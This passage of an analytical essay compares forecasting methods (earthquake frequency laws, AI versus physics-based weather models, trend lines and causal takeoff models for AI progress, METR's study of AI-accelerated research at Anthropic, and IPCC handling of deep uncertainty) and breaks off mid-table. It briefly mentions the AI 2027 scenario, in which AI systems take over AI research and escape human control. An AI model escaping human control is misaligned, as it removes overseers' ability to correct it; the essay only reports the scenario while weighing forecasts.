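where N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or greater in a region. The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. In that case each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. A region with ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more should have about one a year of magnitude 6 or more, and one of magnitude 7 or more each decade. Seismologists have proposed several explanations for the pattern without agreeing on one. Engineers still use it to estimate how often a building will face strong shaking, much as astronomers use small asteroid impacts to estimate large ones.

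The formula can't hold for every magnitude. An earthquake one magnitude higher releases about 32 times as much energy but is only a tenth as common, so earthquakes at each magnitude would together release about three times as much energy as those one magnitude lower. Adding up ever larger magnitudes would give an infinite total, so the curve has to bend downwards at some point.

Physics gives a rough idea of where. The size of an earthquake depends on its seismic moment,

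M₀ = μ × A × D

where μ is the stiffness of the rock, A is the area of fault that slips and D is how far it slips. Faults have a limited length, and below a certain depth the rock is too hot to break suddenly. The largest earthquake ever measured, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5 and broke a stretch of fault roughly a thousand kilometres long. According to the United States Geological Survey, a magnitude 10 earthquake would need a fault running around most of the planet, and nobody knows of one.

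Seismologists combine a descriptive fit for earthquake frequencies with a physical argument for where the fit ends. They need both, and the physical argument can be wrong. Before 2011, official hazard assessments for the coast of north-eastern Japan allowed for earthquakes of around magnitude 8, largely because the historical record and the supposed divisions of the fault suggested nothing bigger. The earthquake there in March 2011 had a magnitude of about 9.

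### Weather forecasts beyond the record

Weather forecasting appeared to be a clear case where physics-based models succeed and models fitted to data fail. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in Science Advances, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI weather models with the leading physics-based one, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For every point on a global grid and every month of the year, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds between 1979 and 2017, the years the AI models were trained on. They then looked for later events that broke those records, and in 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

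Over all weather in 2020, most of the AI models were more accurate than the physics-based model. But for record-breaking weather, the physics-based model beat all of them at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each model had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in its training data, which physical equations do not have. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models had a structural problem with extrapolation.

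Other researchers soon disputed the design. The three AI models each give a single forecast, and their developers trained them to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If such a model forecasts 38°C for days that each have a one in ten chance of passing the record of 40°C, the forecast may be an excellent estimate of the average. But if a researcher later selects only the days on which the record was broken, the forecast will look at least two degrees too cold on each, and the error will be larger when the record was broken by more. The physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather, which sometimes includes extremes, so this selection affects its measured accuracy less.

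Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran a second test on days when a model's own forecast exceeded the record. The physics-based model did better on that test too. The researchers noted that newer probabilistic models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, might smooth less, but expected them to have similar trouble extrapolating because they learned from the same historical data. Tandon (2026) reported in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who was not involved in the study, described the three models as an older generation.

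So far the newer models have done much better than expected. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on heat in 2022 against the European centre's ensemble of 50 physics-based simulations. Depending on the forecast length, 39% to 45% of that year's heat records were hotter than every simulation in the physics ensemble. For the better AI model, the figure was 9% to 17%. That model also scored 24% better than the physics ensemble on a standard measure of probability forecasts for records three days ahead. After a routine statistical correction, the physics forecasts missed about as few records as the AI forecasts, but they still scored worse overall.

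Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, examined weather that beat the old record by larger and larger margins. As the margin grew, the advantage of the four AI systems they tested grew for heat and shrank for wind. They also found that changing only the dataset used as the truth could reverse the rankings of the older models. Even Zhang, with Tobias Biegert and others, has since concluded in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) that the ranking depends heavily on the scoring method. The single-forecast AI models mostly failed by missing extremes and the physics-based model by raising false alarms, and different scores penalize these mistakes differently.

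The 2026 study is therefore weak evidence that fits generally fail outside their data. But the two tests of newer models cover a single year, and all of these records are local. A temperature that has never occurred in London in July is ordinary in Delhi, so the models may have learned how such heat behaves from other places. The global climate was also still close to that of the training data. The AI models still depend on physics, because they start each forecast from a physics-based system's estimate of the current weather. These tests don't answer Gavin's objection that a model trained on recent weather has no basis for predicting a much warmer world.

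### Experts and trend lines on AI tests

The most important comparison for AI is between extrapolated trends and expert judgment, and the experts have done badly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the resolved questions from its 2022 tournament. The participants had given the following chances to results as good as those AI systems had achieved by mid-2025.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
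|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who worry less about AI risk, underestimated it by more. In 2026 the institute reported that recent test results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress. Expert forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The same researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than their date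 for such machines.

Trend forecasts do not depend on how a question is worded, but some have predicted AI test scores less accurately than experts did. When Hendrycks and colleagues released the MATH test in 2021, the best language models scored under 7%. They calculated that, if the trend in scores with model size held, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 40%, about 10²⁴ times as many as the largest models then had. Professional forecasters commissioned by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022. That month, Google's Minerva scored 50% with 540 billion parameters.

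Google trained Minerva on a large body of scientific and mathematical text, had it reason step by step, and chose each answer by a vote among many attempts. The 2021 trend came from models of different sizes at one point in time, so only size varied. A trend over time includes the effects of better training data and techniques even if the forecaster hasn't identified them, which is one reason such trends have done better.

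The time-horizon trend is an example. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Extending the trend gives about two and a half hours for November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, but METR measured that model at nearly five. The projection was correct in direction and roughly correct in size, but after nine months it was too low by a factor of two. Forecasters who fit different stretches of the series now get quite different dates.

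In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Grey and Segerie treat the habit of underestimating AI as a danger because safety measures then lag behind. That is sensible, but repeated underestimates are also a problem for the view that AI progress is regular. When a quantity keeps exceeding both expert forecasts and the extrapolated trend, a forecaster can be confident that it is growing but much less confident about how fast.

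### What separated the successes from the failures

Having a known mechanism did not separate accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones. Forecasters could predict solar costs and estimate how often earthquakes occur without one, while energy models with plenty of engineering detail were wrong about solar power by a wide margin.

The successful forecasters predicted the same quantity they had measured. Farmer and Lafond used past costs to predict later costs, and seismologists use past earthquake counts to predict future ones. The weather dispute was about models that developers had trained to predict averages and researchers then judged on extremes. Scaling laws are fitted to loss, so using them to predict abilities means predicting a different quantity from the one measured.

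The cost forecasters also had many similar cases to learn from. With 53 technologies and thousands of hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond could estimate the likely error of a forecast based on a single short series. AI has one history, and Sarma and colleagues report that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check its calibration. A forecaster could borrow the error model from other technologies, but that assumes AI improves the way chemicals and solar panels do. Amodei expects AI systems that are good at research to help build their successors, and if he is right, the borrowed error estimates would be too small.

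Where extrapolation worked, the driver of the trend also continued. Production of most of the 62 technologies kept growing, and Nagy and colleagues note that their data contain too few serious declines in production to test the laws under those conditions. Spending on chips and researchers drives the AI trend, and it has also grown throughout the period forecasters have studied.

Confidence in a trend should also depend on how far it is extrapolated. Cost forecasts held up for up to about twenty years, based on series often not much longer than that, and seismologists know roughly where their curve must end. The 2021 extrapolation of MATH scores went 24 orders of magnitude past its data. By these standards, a forecast that AI systems will handle longer tasks in a year than they do now is well founded, but a forecast of how long those tasks will be in 2036 is not.

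## The view that the trends should be built into causal models

Some researchers want to forecast AI progress the way climate scientists forecast warming, by modeling its causes and calculating the result. Unlike a fitted line, a causal model gives a different forecast if AI companies run short of chips, double their research staff or hand the research over to AI systems. It can also include AI speeding up its own development, which is barely present in past data.

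### What goes into the models

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published an influential early model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Takeoff here means the period in which AI goes from being able to do a modest share of human mental work to being able to do all of it. The model's main quantity is effective compute, which is the product of the money spent on a training run, the number of operations a dollar buys and the efficiency of the software. Better algorithms count as extra compute because they let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations.

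He then assumes that AI can do a larger share of tasks as effective compute rises. His central guess was that training a system to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms, and that training one to do 20% of them would take about a ten-thousandth as much. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, developers would cross that gap in four years. In the model they can cross it faster, because AI systems that do some of the research help improve chips and software, and because investors spend more once they see AI doing useful work. Davidson's median estimate was that crossing the gap would take about three years.

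GATE, which the research institute Epoch AI released in 2025, combines a similar account of AI development with a model of economic growth. Epoch describes it as an integrated assessment model, like those that governments use to study the energy transition. In GATE, AI takes over tasks as effective compute rises, and output grows. The model calculates how much of that output should go to chips, research and consumption, so investment in AI is a result of the model rather than an input.

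However, GATE calculates the best path for society, which companies need not follow. At launch, its default settings implied that the world should already have been investing trillions of dollars in AI, many times what companies were spending. Either real investors were less sure of the payoff, or they could not capture enough of it, or the settings were wrong. Epoch offers GATE as a sandbox for trying out assumptions, a more modest use than forecasting.

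The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, built its model to predict when AI will reach certain capabilities. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and then escape human control. Its researchers replaced the forecasting model behind that scenario in December 2025 and have updated their forecasts since. The newer model first uses METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will be able to do all of a company's programming. It then estimates when AI will match the best people at "research taste", or skill in choosing which experiments to run, and how long superintelligence will take after that.

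| Model | Measured inputs | Guessed inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | Training budgets, chip prices, past gains from research on chips and algorithms | Compute needed to do all cognitive tasks; size of the gap from 20% to 100% | Length of the takeoff |
| GATE | Chip prices, standard economic data, past gains from research | Compute needed for full automation; how the tasks are spread below that level; how quickly investment can rise | Investment, automation and economic growth |
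| AI Futures model | Time horizons, growth in compute and research staff | Time horizon at which AI can replace programmers; how research taste improves with effective compute | Dates of full coding automation and superintelligence |

All of these models use accounting and measured trends to estimate effective compute, but rely on guesses about how much of it a given ability requires. The energy models that mispredicted solar power had the same weakness in their guesses about future costs. A causal structure improves a forecast only if someone can measure the quantities that matter most in it. Like the fitted curves, the causal models of AI leave out harm.

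### When AI research speeds itself up

The models differ in many details but share a view of how software improves. In a simple version, software efficiency A grows at the proportional rate

g = c × R^a × A^(−b)

where R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. The exponent b describes how much harder the next improvement becomes after the easy ones are gone.

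As long as people do the research, efficiency can grow steadily only if research effort keeps growing. If research effort R grows at a constant rate n, efficiency growth settles at the rate g = (a/b) × n, at which the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty. A smooth past trend in algorithms may therefore depend on the rapid hiring that accompanied it.

Once AI does the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives

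g = c × A^(a − b)

If a is greater than b, each improvement speeds up the next. If a is smaller than b, progress continues but slows. With b = 1 and a = 1.2, a tenfold rise in A multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. If a is 0.8 instead, the same rise multiplies it by 10^(−0.2), or about 0.6.

These differences compound quickly. Suppose efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research. After three years, constant growth would make software 27 times more efficient, compared with about 217 times if a = 1.2 and about 13 times if a = 0.8. With a = 1.2, the equation also gives infinite efficiency after about four and a half years, which is impossible. Some physical or mathematical limit must stop the process earlier, but the equation does not show where.

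Forecasters therefore need to know whether the ratio a/b is above or below 1. In principle they can calculate it from past data, because it equals g/n when growth is steady. If efficiency tripled each year while research effort grew 2.5-fold, the ratio is 1.2, but if effort grew fourfold, it is about 0.8. Nobody can measure research effort well enough to tell these cases apart with much confidence, because it combines people of very different ability, the chips on which they run experiments, and ideas that companies borrow from one another. In 2024, researchers at Epoch estimated the ratio for several kinds of software and found it was below 1 for chess programs and above 1 for image recognition. Davidson and a colleague later used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software.

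The calculation also depends on chips, because AI researchers may lack the computing power to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of automated AI research, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI multiplies labour while the supply of research chips stays fixed, an exponent of 1.2 on total effort becomes 0.66 on labour alone, and the feedback dies out.

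This formula assumes that thinking can replace experimenting to a particular degree. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure that degree in 2025 with data from four AI companies. Extra researchers could easily make up for scarce chips in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to learn anything about the largest models. The question was still open in July 2026, when METR presented new work by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on whether such feedback could sustain itself.

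### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It mainly concerned the curve that Kokotajlo's group used to extend METR's time horizons in the *AI 2027* timelines model. In one of the model's main cases, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

Under this rule, the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months. The starting horizon has little effect on the forecast. Going from one hour to about a thousand hours, or six months of full-time work, takes ten doublings and 29 months. Starting from one second takes about 22 doublings but adds only 11 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it would add more than four years. titotal argued that because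 the forecast depends so little on what AI can currently do, it comes almost entirely from the choice of curve.

He also found that the curve fitted METR's earlier measurements badly when he extended it back in time, and that a graph the team had circulated did not show the curve the model used. Eli Lifland, who led the timelines work, accepted some of these points, including the one about the graph, and the team made corrections. He still defended the accelerating curve, arguing that a system that can do any task a person can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon, so if such systems will ever exist, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. He also argued that every forecast of advanced AI relies on judgment, and that titotal had not offered a better forecast.

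Lifland's argument is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, if AI reaches that level. It doesn't support the assumptions that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last or that the bend starts in 2025, and these assumptions determine the date. Later measurements were above the old seven-month trend, but a shorter constant doubling time would also explain them. titotal's broader objection, that many readers mistook guesses for a result because they came with code and simulations, applies to any of these models.

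The December 2025 version put the full automation of coding several years later than the original model. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. Within a year, METR had evidence that this speed-up was already large.

### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is accelerating AI research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data. According to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length, they saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They did not ask to try the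 unreleased models.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines a model's results on many tests. METR found that the scores of successive Anthropic models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumed spread of difficulty among test questions moves the estimate to anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted about equally well (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR judged overall, though not all of its team agreed, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast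 as before on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its staff thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025. They guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of it, partly because it had begun at about the time Anthropic's models became able to write code for hours without help. Anthropic staff also told METR that AI let researchers try many more ideas. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

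In return for access, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from what METR published. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

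Under the IPCC's rules, evidence that other researchers cannot examine would do little to raise confidence. METR's judgment is still more credible than a company's own claim, because METR has access and is independent of the company's conclusions. But the 80% figure is an expert estimate of a cause, with no published calculation behind it.

### What caused the speed-up

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster the researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. Overall progress comes from both training compute and software. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. Software progress depends on both experiments and labour.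 If these matter equally, tripling it requires nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that this step takes about four to nine times as much labour, and raises the figure to perhaps ten because a year of faster progress has used up many of the easier improvements.

Greenblatt's exponents give similar results. The figures below assume that software and training compute contributed equally to past progress and that research compute continued on its past trend.

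| Increase in research labour from AI | Pace of software progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.3 times |

There is little independent evidence on the first column. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good as the old. For example, if coding carries a third of the weight in a researcher's output, eight times as much code doubles the total. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. His estimate covers only coding tools, and the models improved again after June, so it neither supports nor contradicts a figure of ten for October.

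*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, attributes much of the speed-up to a different input, the compute used for research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also use chips to run experiments. If AI gave Anthropic's researchers many more ideas to test, the company had a strong reason to buy more chips for testing them. When Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. With Greenblatt's exponents, software progress triples if labour and research compute both triple relative to their old paths. If only labour increased, it would have to rise more than sevenfold to have the same effect.

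How much of the speed-up to credit to AI depends partly on the question. The company may have bought the extra chips because AI made them useful, in which case AI caused some of the purchase. The distinction between AI labour and chips still matters for a forecast, because AI labour could in principle keep multiplying as the software improves, while research chips cost money and take time to make. A shortage or a regulator can therefore more easily slow a speed-up that relies heavily on chips.

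Another explanation does not require feedback. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's scores on the public index also started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited that change to AI doing the research. Anthropic's change came a year later and was about the same size, so it may have come from Anthropic adopting the same training method. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before the break, so this explanation requires that Anthropic only later used the method on a large enough scale.

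The philosopher Toby Ord offers another explanation of the scores. Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) reports that allowing for the jump leaves a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, which were the main evidence it could publish. He is right about how METR reached its view, but outside readers cannot use the unpublished evidence to choose between these explanations.

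Anthropic's position has moved towards METR's. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to stronger protections once AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it might soon meet that threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, it said in a later filing that it had met the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models.

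### How far anyone has tested the models

Economists tested cost curves on past cases, but nobody can test these models that way. Davidson's takeoff, the automated economy in GATE and the superintelligence in the AI Futures model have not happened, and no earlier technology automated its own research. Modellers can check the inputs and the forecasts of the early stages against new data, but a good match would leave the later stages untested.

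Forecasts of the early stages have had mixed success. *AI 2027* predicted that a speed-up like the one METR found would come in early 2027, a few months later than METR found it. Greenblatt, whose formula several of these analysts use, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and has since said he was seriously wrong. His error shows that a reasonable formula helps little when its main input is too low. In the table above, a twofold increase in labour gives a speed-up of 1.2, and a tenfold increase gives 2.3.

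Evidence from real work at OpenAI favours slower forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this progress is far behind both the *AI 2027* projections and extrapolations of METR's chart, and that the gap has been growing. He uses almost no data from Anthropic because it has published less. The two sets of evidence are compatible, since the two companies may be progressing at different speeds and AI can help researchers a lot without finishing whole tasks alone, but they give a modeller very different starting values.

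OpenAI's figures also cast doubt on how the models treat automation. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Davidson's model and GATE have AI take over tasks in order as effective compute rises. If a few hard-to-automate tasks hold up the rest, automating 90% of the work may speed up research much less than that figure suggests, and automating the last of those tasks may then speed it up suddenly.

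In the feedback equation, if a is greater than b after allowing for the supply of chips, progress should keep accelerating without unusual growth in staff or computing. If a is smaller, Anthropic's growth rate should gradually fall back after the initial boost. Outside researchers might be able to tell which case holds from a few more years of test scores, but only if they can also see how staff, experiment chips and AI use changed over those years. Anthropic has withheld much of that information. OpenAI has published some of its own and wants governments to require AI companies to track and report such indicators.

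## The view that policy does not need high confidence

Outside researchers may not know for years whether AI can keep accelerating its own development, and some people who work on risk think governments should not wait to find out. They point to climate policy, which already takes account of dangers that climate models handle badly.

### Ice sheets and the Atlantic overturning

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edge hold back the ice behind them. If the shelves break up, two processes could make the ice loss self-reinforcing. Where the ground slopes downwards inland, a glacier's front gets thicker as it retreats into deeper water, and thicker ice flows out faster. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. In marine ice cliff instability, a cliff too tall to support its own weight collapses and exposes another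 tall cliff behind it. Nobody has watched either process destroy a large part of an ice sheet, so modellers disagree about when each would start and how fast it would go.

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Warming and fresh meltwater make the northern water lighter, so less of it sinks. Climate models include this process but differ in how much weakening they project.

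The IPCC gave the following ratings in its Sixth Assessment Report. The sea-level figures are rises above the 1995–2014 average, and "very high emissions" means a scenario in which carbon dioxide emissions roughly double by 2050.

| Finding | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sea level keeps rising throughout this century | Virtually certain |
| With very high emissions, it rises 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 | Likely, medium confidence |
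| With very high emissions, it rises by close to 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 | Low confidence, but "cannot be ruled out" |
| The Atlantic circulation weakens this century | Very likely, high confidence in the decline |
| Size of that weakening | Low confidence |
| The circulation does not collapse abruptly before 2100 | Medium confidence |
| If it does collapse, rain belts and monsoons shift abruptly | Very likely |

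The "very likely" in the last row applies only if the circulation collapses, and the IPCC gave no probability for the collapse itself. The R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021), a commentary from a free-market American think tank, describes a collapse before 2100 as unlikely but argues that the total risk could far outweigh that of most high-probability effects. This reasoning is common for such outcomes, but calling a collapse "unlikely" is more precise than the evidence allows.

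The IPCC's name for the category, "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", encourages that reading, but its definition covers outcomes "whose probability of occurrence is low or not well known" and whose effects could be severe. Some of these outcomes do have a low estimated probability, such as a climate sensitivity above 5°C, which IPCC authors include because it lies outside their very likely range. They have no reliable probability for ice-sheet instability. 10 New Insights in Climate Science, a review of recent climate research, stresses that scientists do not necessarily know that these events are unlikely.

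The IPCC has high confidence that abrupt changes, such as much faster Antarctic melting, cannot be ruled out. It also has high confidence that low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes become more probable as the planet warms.

The IPCC uses storylines to describe some outcomes outside its likely range. A storyline is an account of a physically plausible chain of events and its consequences. In the ice-sheet storyline, Antarctic ice shelves disintegrate earlier than projected, marine ice-sheet instability and marine ice-cliff instability set in around the continent, and Greenland loses ice faster than expected. According to a passage quoted in RealClimate (2021), these events could together add more than a metre to sea-level rise by 2100 if emissions are high. The IPCC's sea-level graph shows the storyline as a dashed line above the shaded likely range. The line marks the 83rd percentile of the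 projections that include the uncertain processes, so about one in six of those projections is higher.

Because the ice models were unreliable, the IPCC also used a survey of experts and a smaller, more detailed exercise in expert judgment. Critics reject this kind of evidence in forecasts of AI catastrophe.

### Acting without a probability

In its 2001 report the IPCC defined levels of confidence as ranges of probability, so that very low confidence meant a chance of 0 to 5%. A poorly understood danger therefore looked the same as an improbable one. The IPCC's 2010 guidance put confidence and probability on separate scales. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), by researchers most of whom have written for the IPCC, reports that a 2012 special report on extreme events emphasised telling policymakers about extremes even without high confidence, and that the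 Fifth Assessment Report then included far more low-confidence findings that mattered for decisions.

Deep uncertainty, as the IPCC defines it, exists when experts do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how probable its outcomes are, or how to value them. Planners who work under it search for conditions in which a proposed policy would fail, rather than choosing the best policy for their best prediction. They prefer policies that do acceptably well in many futures and can change as evidence arrives.

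With very low emissions, a sea wall that fails after one metre of sea-level rise would probably last beyond 2150, when the IPCC's likely range is 0.37 to 0.86 metres. With very high emissions, the sea reaches one metre around 2100 at the top of the likely range, and well before 2100 in the ice-sheet storyline. The planner doesn't need a probability for the storyline to see that the wall might fail decades early. The useful questions are how long a replacement would take to build, what measurements of the ice would give enough warning, and whether foundations that could carry a taller wall are cheap enough to build now. Flood planners in the Netherlands and New Zealand use this method.

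Proponents argue from this practice that authors can report a severe outcome at low confidence, and governments can act on it, as long as the confidence rating is stated. The rating describes the evidence, but a decision also depends on the size of the possible loss and the cost of avoiding it. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 200. It is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 0.5%, so a government can justify it knowing only that the chance is between 2% and 20%. But if the range is 0.1% to 20%, the calculation doesn't show whether the precaution is worth taking, and the government has to decide how much to pay for protection it may not need.

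### Four scenarios for AI in 2030

The closest official counterpart for AI is a set of four scenarios that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, prepared with expert advice and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The OECD treats all four as plausible and doesn't assign them probabilities.

| Progress after 2025 | AI systems in 2030 | What would lead there | Earlier technology |
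|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make mistakes and need detailed instructions and checking | Training gains, computing power or investment dry up | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off |
| Slows | Work as useful assistants that can correct their own errors on longer tasks, but learn new skills poorly | Returns fall, and chips, data and energy run short | Antibiotics, which scientists discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and more slowly afterwards |
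| Continues | Do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the direction | Compute and data keep growing, and better methods overcome current weaknesses | Computer chips |
| Accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own | Major algorithmic breakthroughs, with AI contributing more to its own development | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

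The report says policymakers could underestimate abilities that are emerging quickly or overreact to technical advances that turn out to have little practical use. It concludes that they need contingency plans for several scenarios, but it makes no specific policy recommendations.

Regulators who are unsure of a trend can still test a policy against a range of scenarios. Suppose a law applies only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. Studies estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. After four years, developers would need 1/16 of the original compute at the slow rate, 1/81 at the middle rate and about 1/1,300 at the fast one. In each case the law would miss models as capable as those it was written to cover. A regulator with the power to lower the threshold could respond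 to any of these rates without knowing the rate in advance.

Unlike the IPCC's emissions scenarios, which are inputs to climate models, the OECD scenarios describe the outcome directly, so no model connects them to choices about spending or regulation. They also cover only AI capabilities, and none includes a catastrophe. *AI 2027* is closer to the ice-sheet storyline because it follows a chain of events through to loss of control, but its steps rest on its writers' judgment rather than on known physical processes.

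Scenarios can also become outdated. Critics of the IPCC's very high emissions scenario doubt that the world will follow it, given recent changes in the energy sector, and the figure of 2 metres by 2100 assumes that it does. The IPCC kept the scenario partly because warming could change the carbon cycle in ways that raise carbon dioxide to similar levels even with lower emissions. For AI, the first scenario assumes that progress stopped after 2025. METR found that Anthropic's models improved faster in the following year, which makes that version out of date, although progress could still stall later, at a higher level. The report, published in February 2026, also says that researchers had almost no data on whether AI speeds up its own development, and METR's study has since provided some.

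### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes changing the numbers that experts give. Lohn argues that a single probability mixes uncertainty from randomness, such as which side of a die will land face up, with uncertainty from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides. He thinks most of the uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe comes from ignorance.

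In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. The problem is to estimate the chance of rolling a star.

One of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence for a star has a weight of 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so at most four could have stars, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones will give a probability of 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

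If each hidden side is equally likely to have a star or be blank, the probability is 5/12, or about 42%. Belief and plausibility do not depend on that assumption, and they stay at 1/6 and 4/6 until someone sees another side. Plausibility then falls to 3/6 if that side is blank, or belief rises to 2/6 if it has a star. The other figure does not change in either case.

For AI, Lohn asks each expert to divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Then

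belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

He applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The groups gave only probabilities, so the divisions below are possible interpretations of their answers.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
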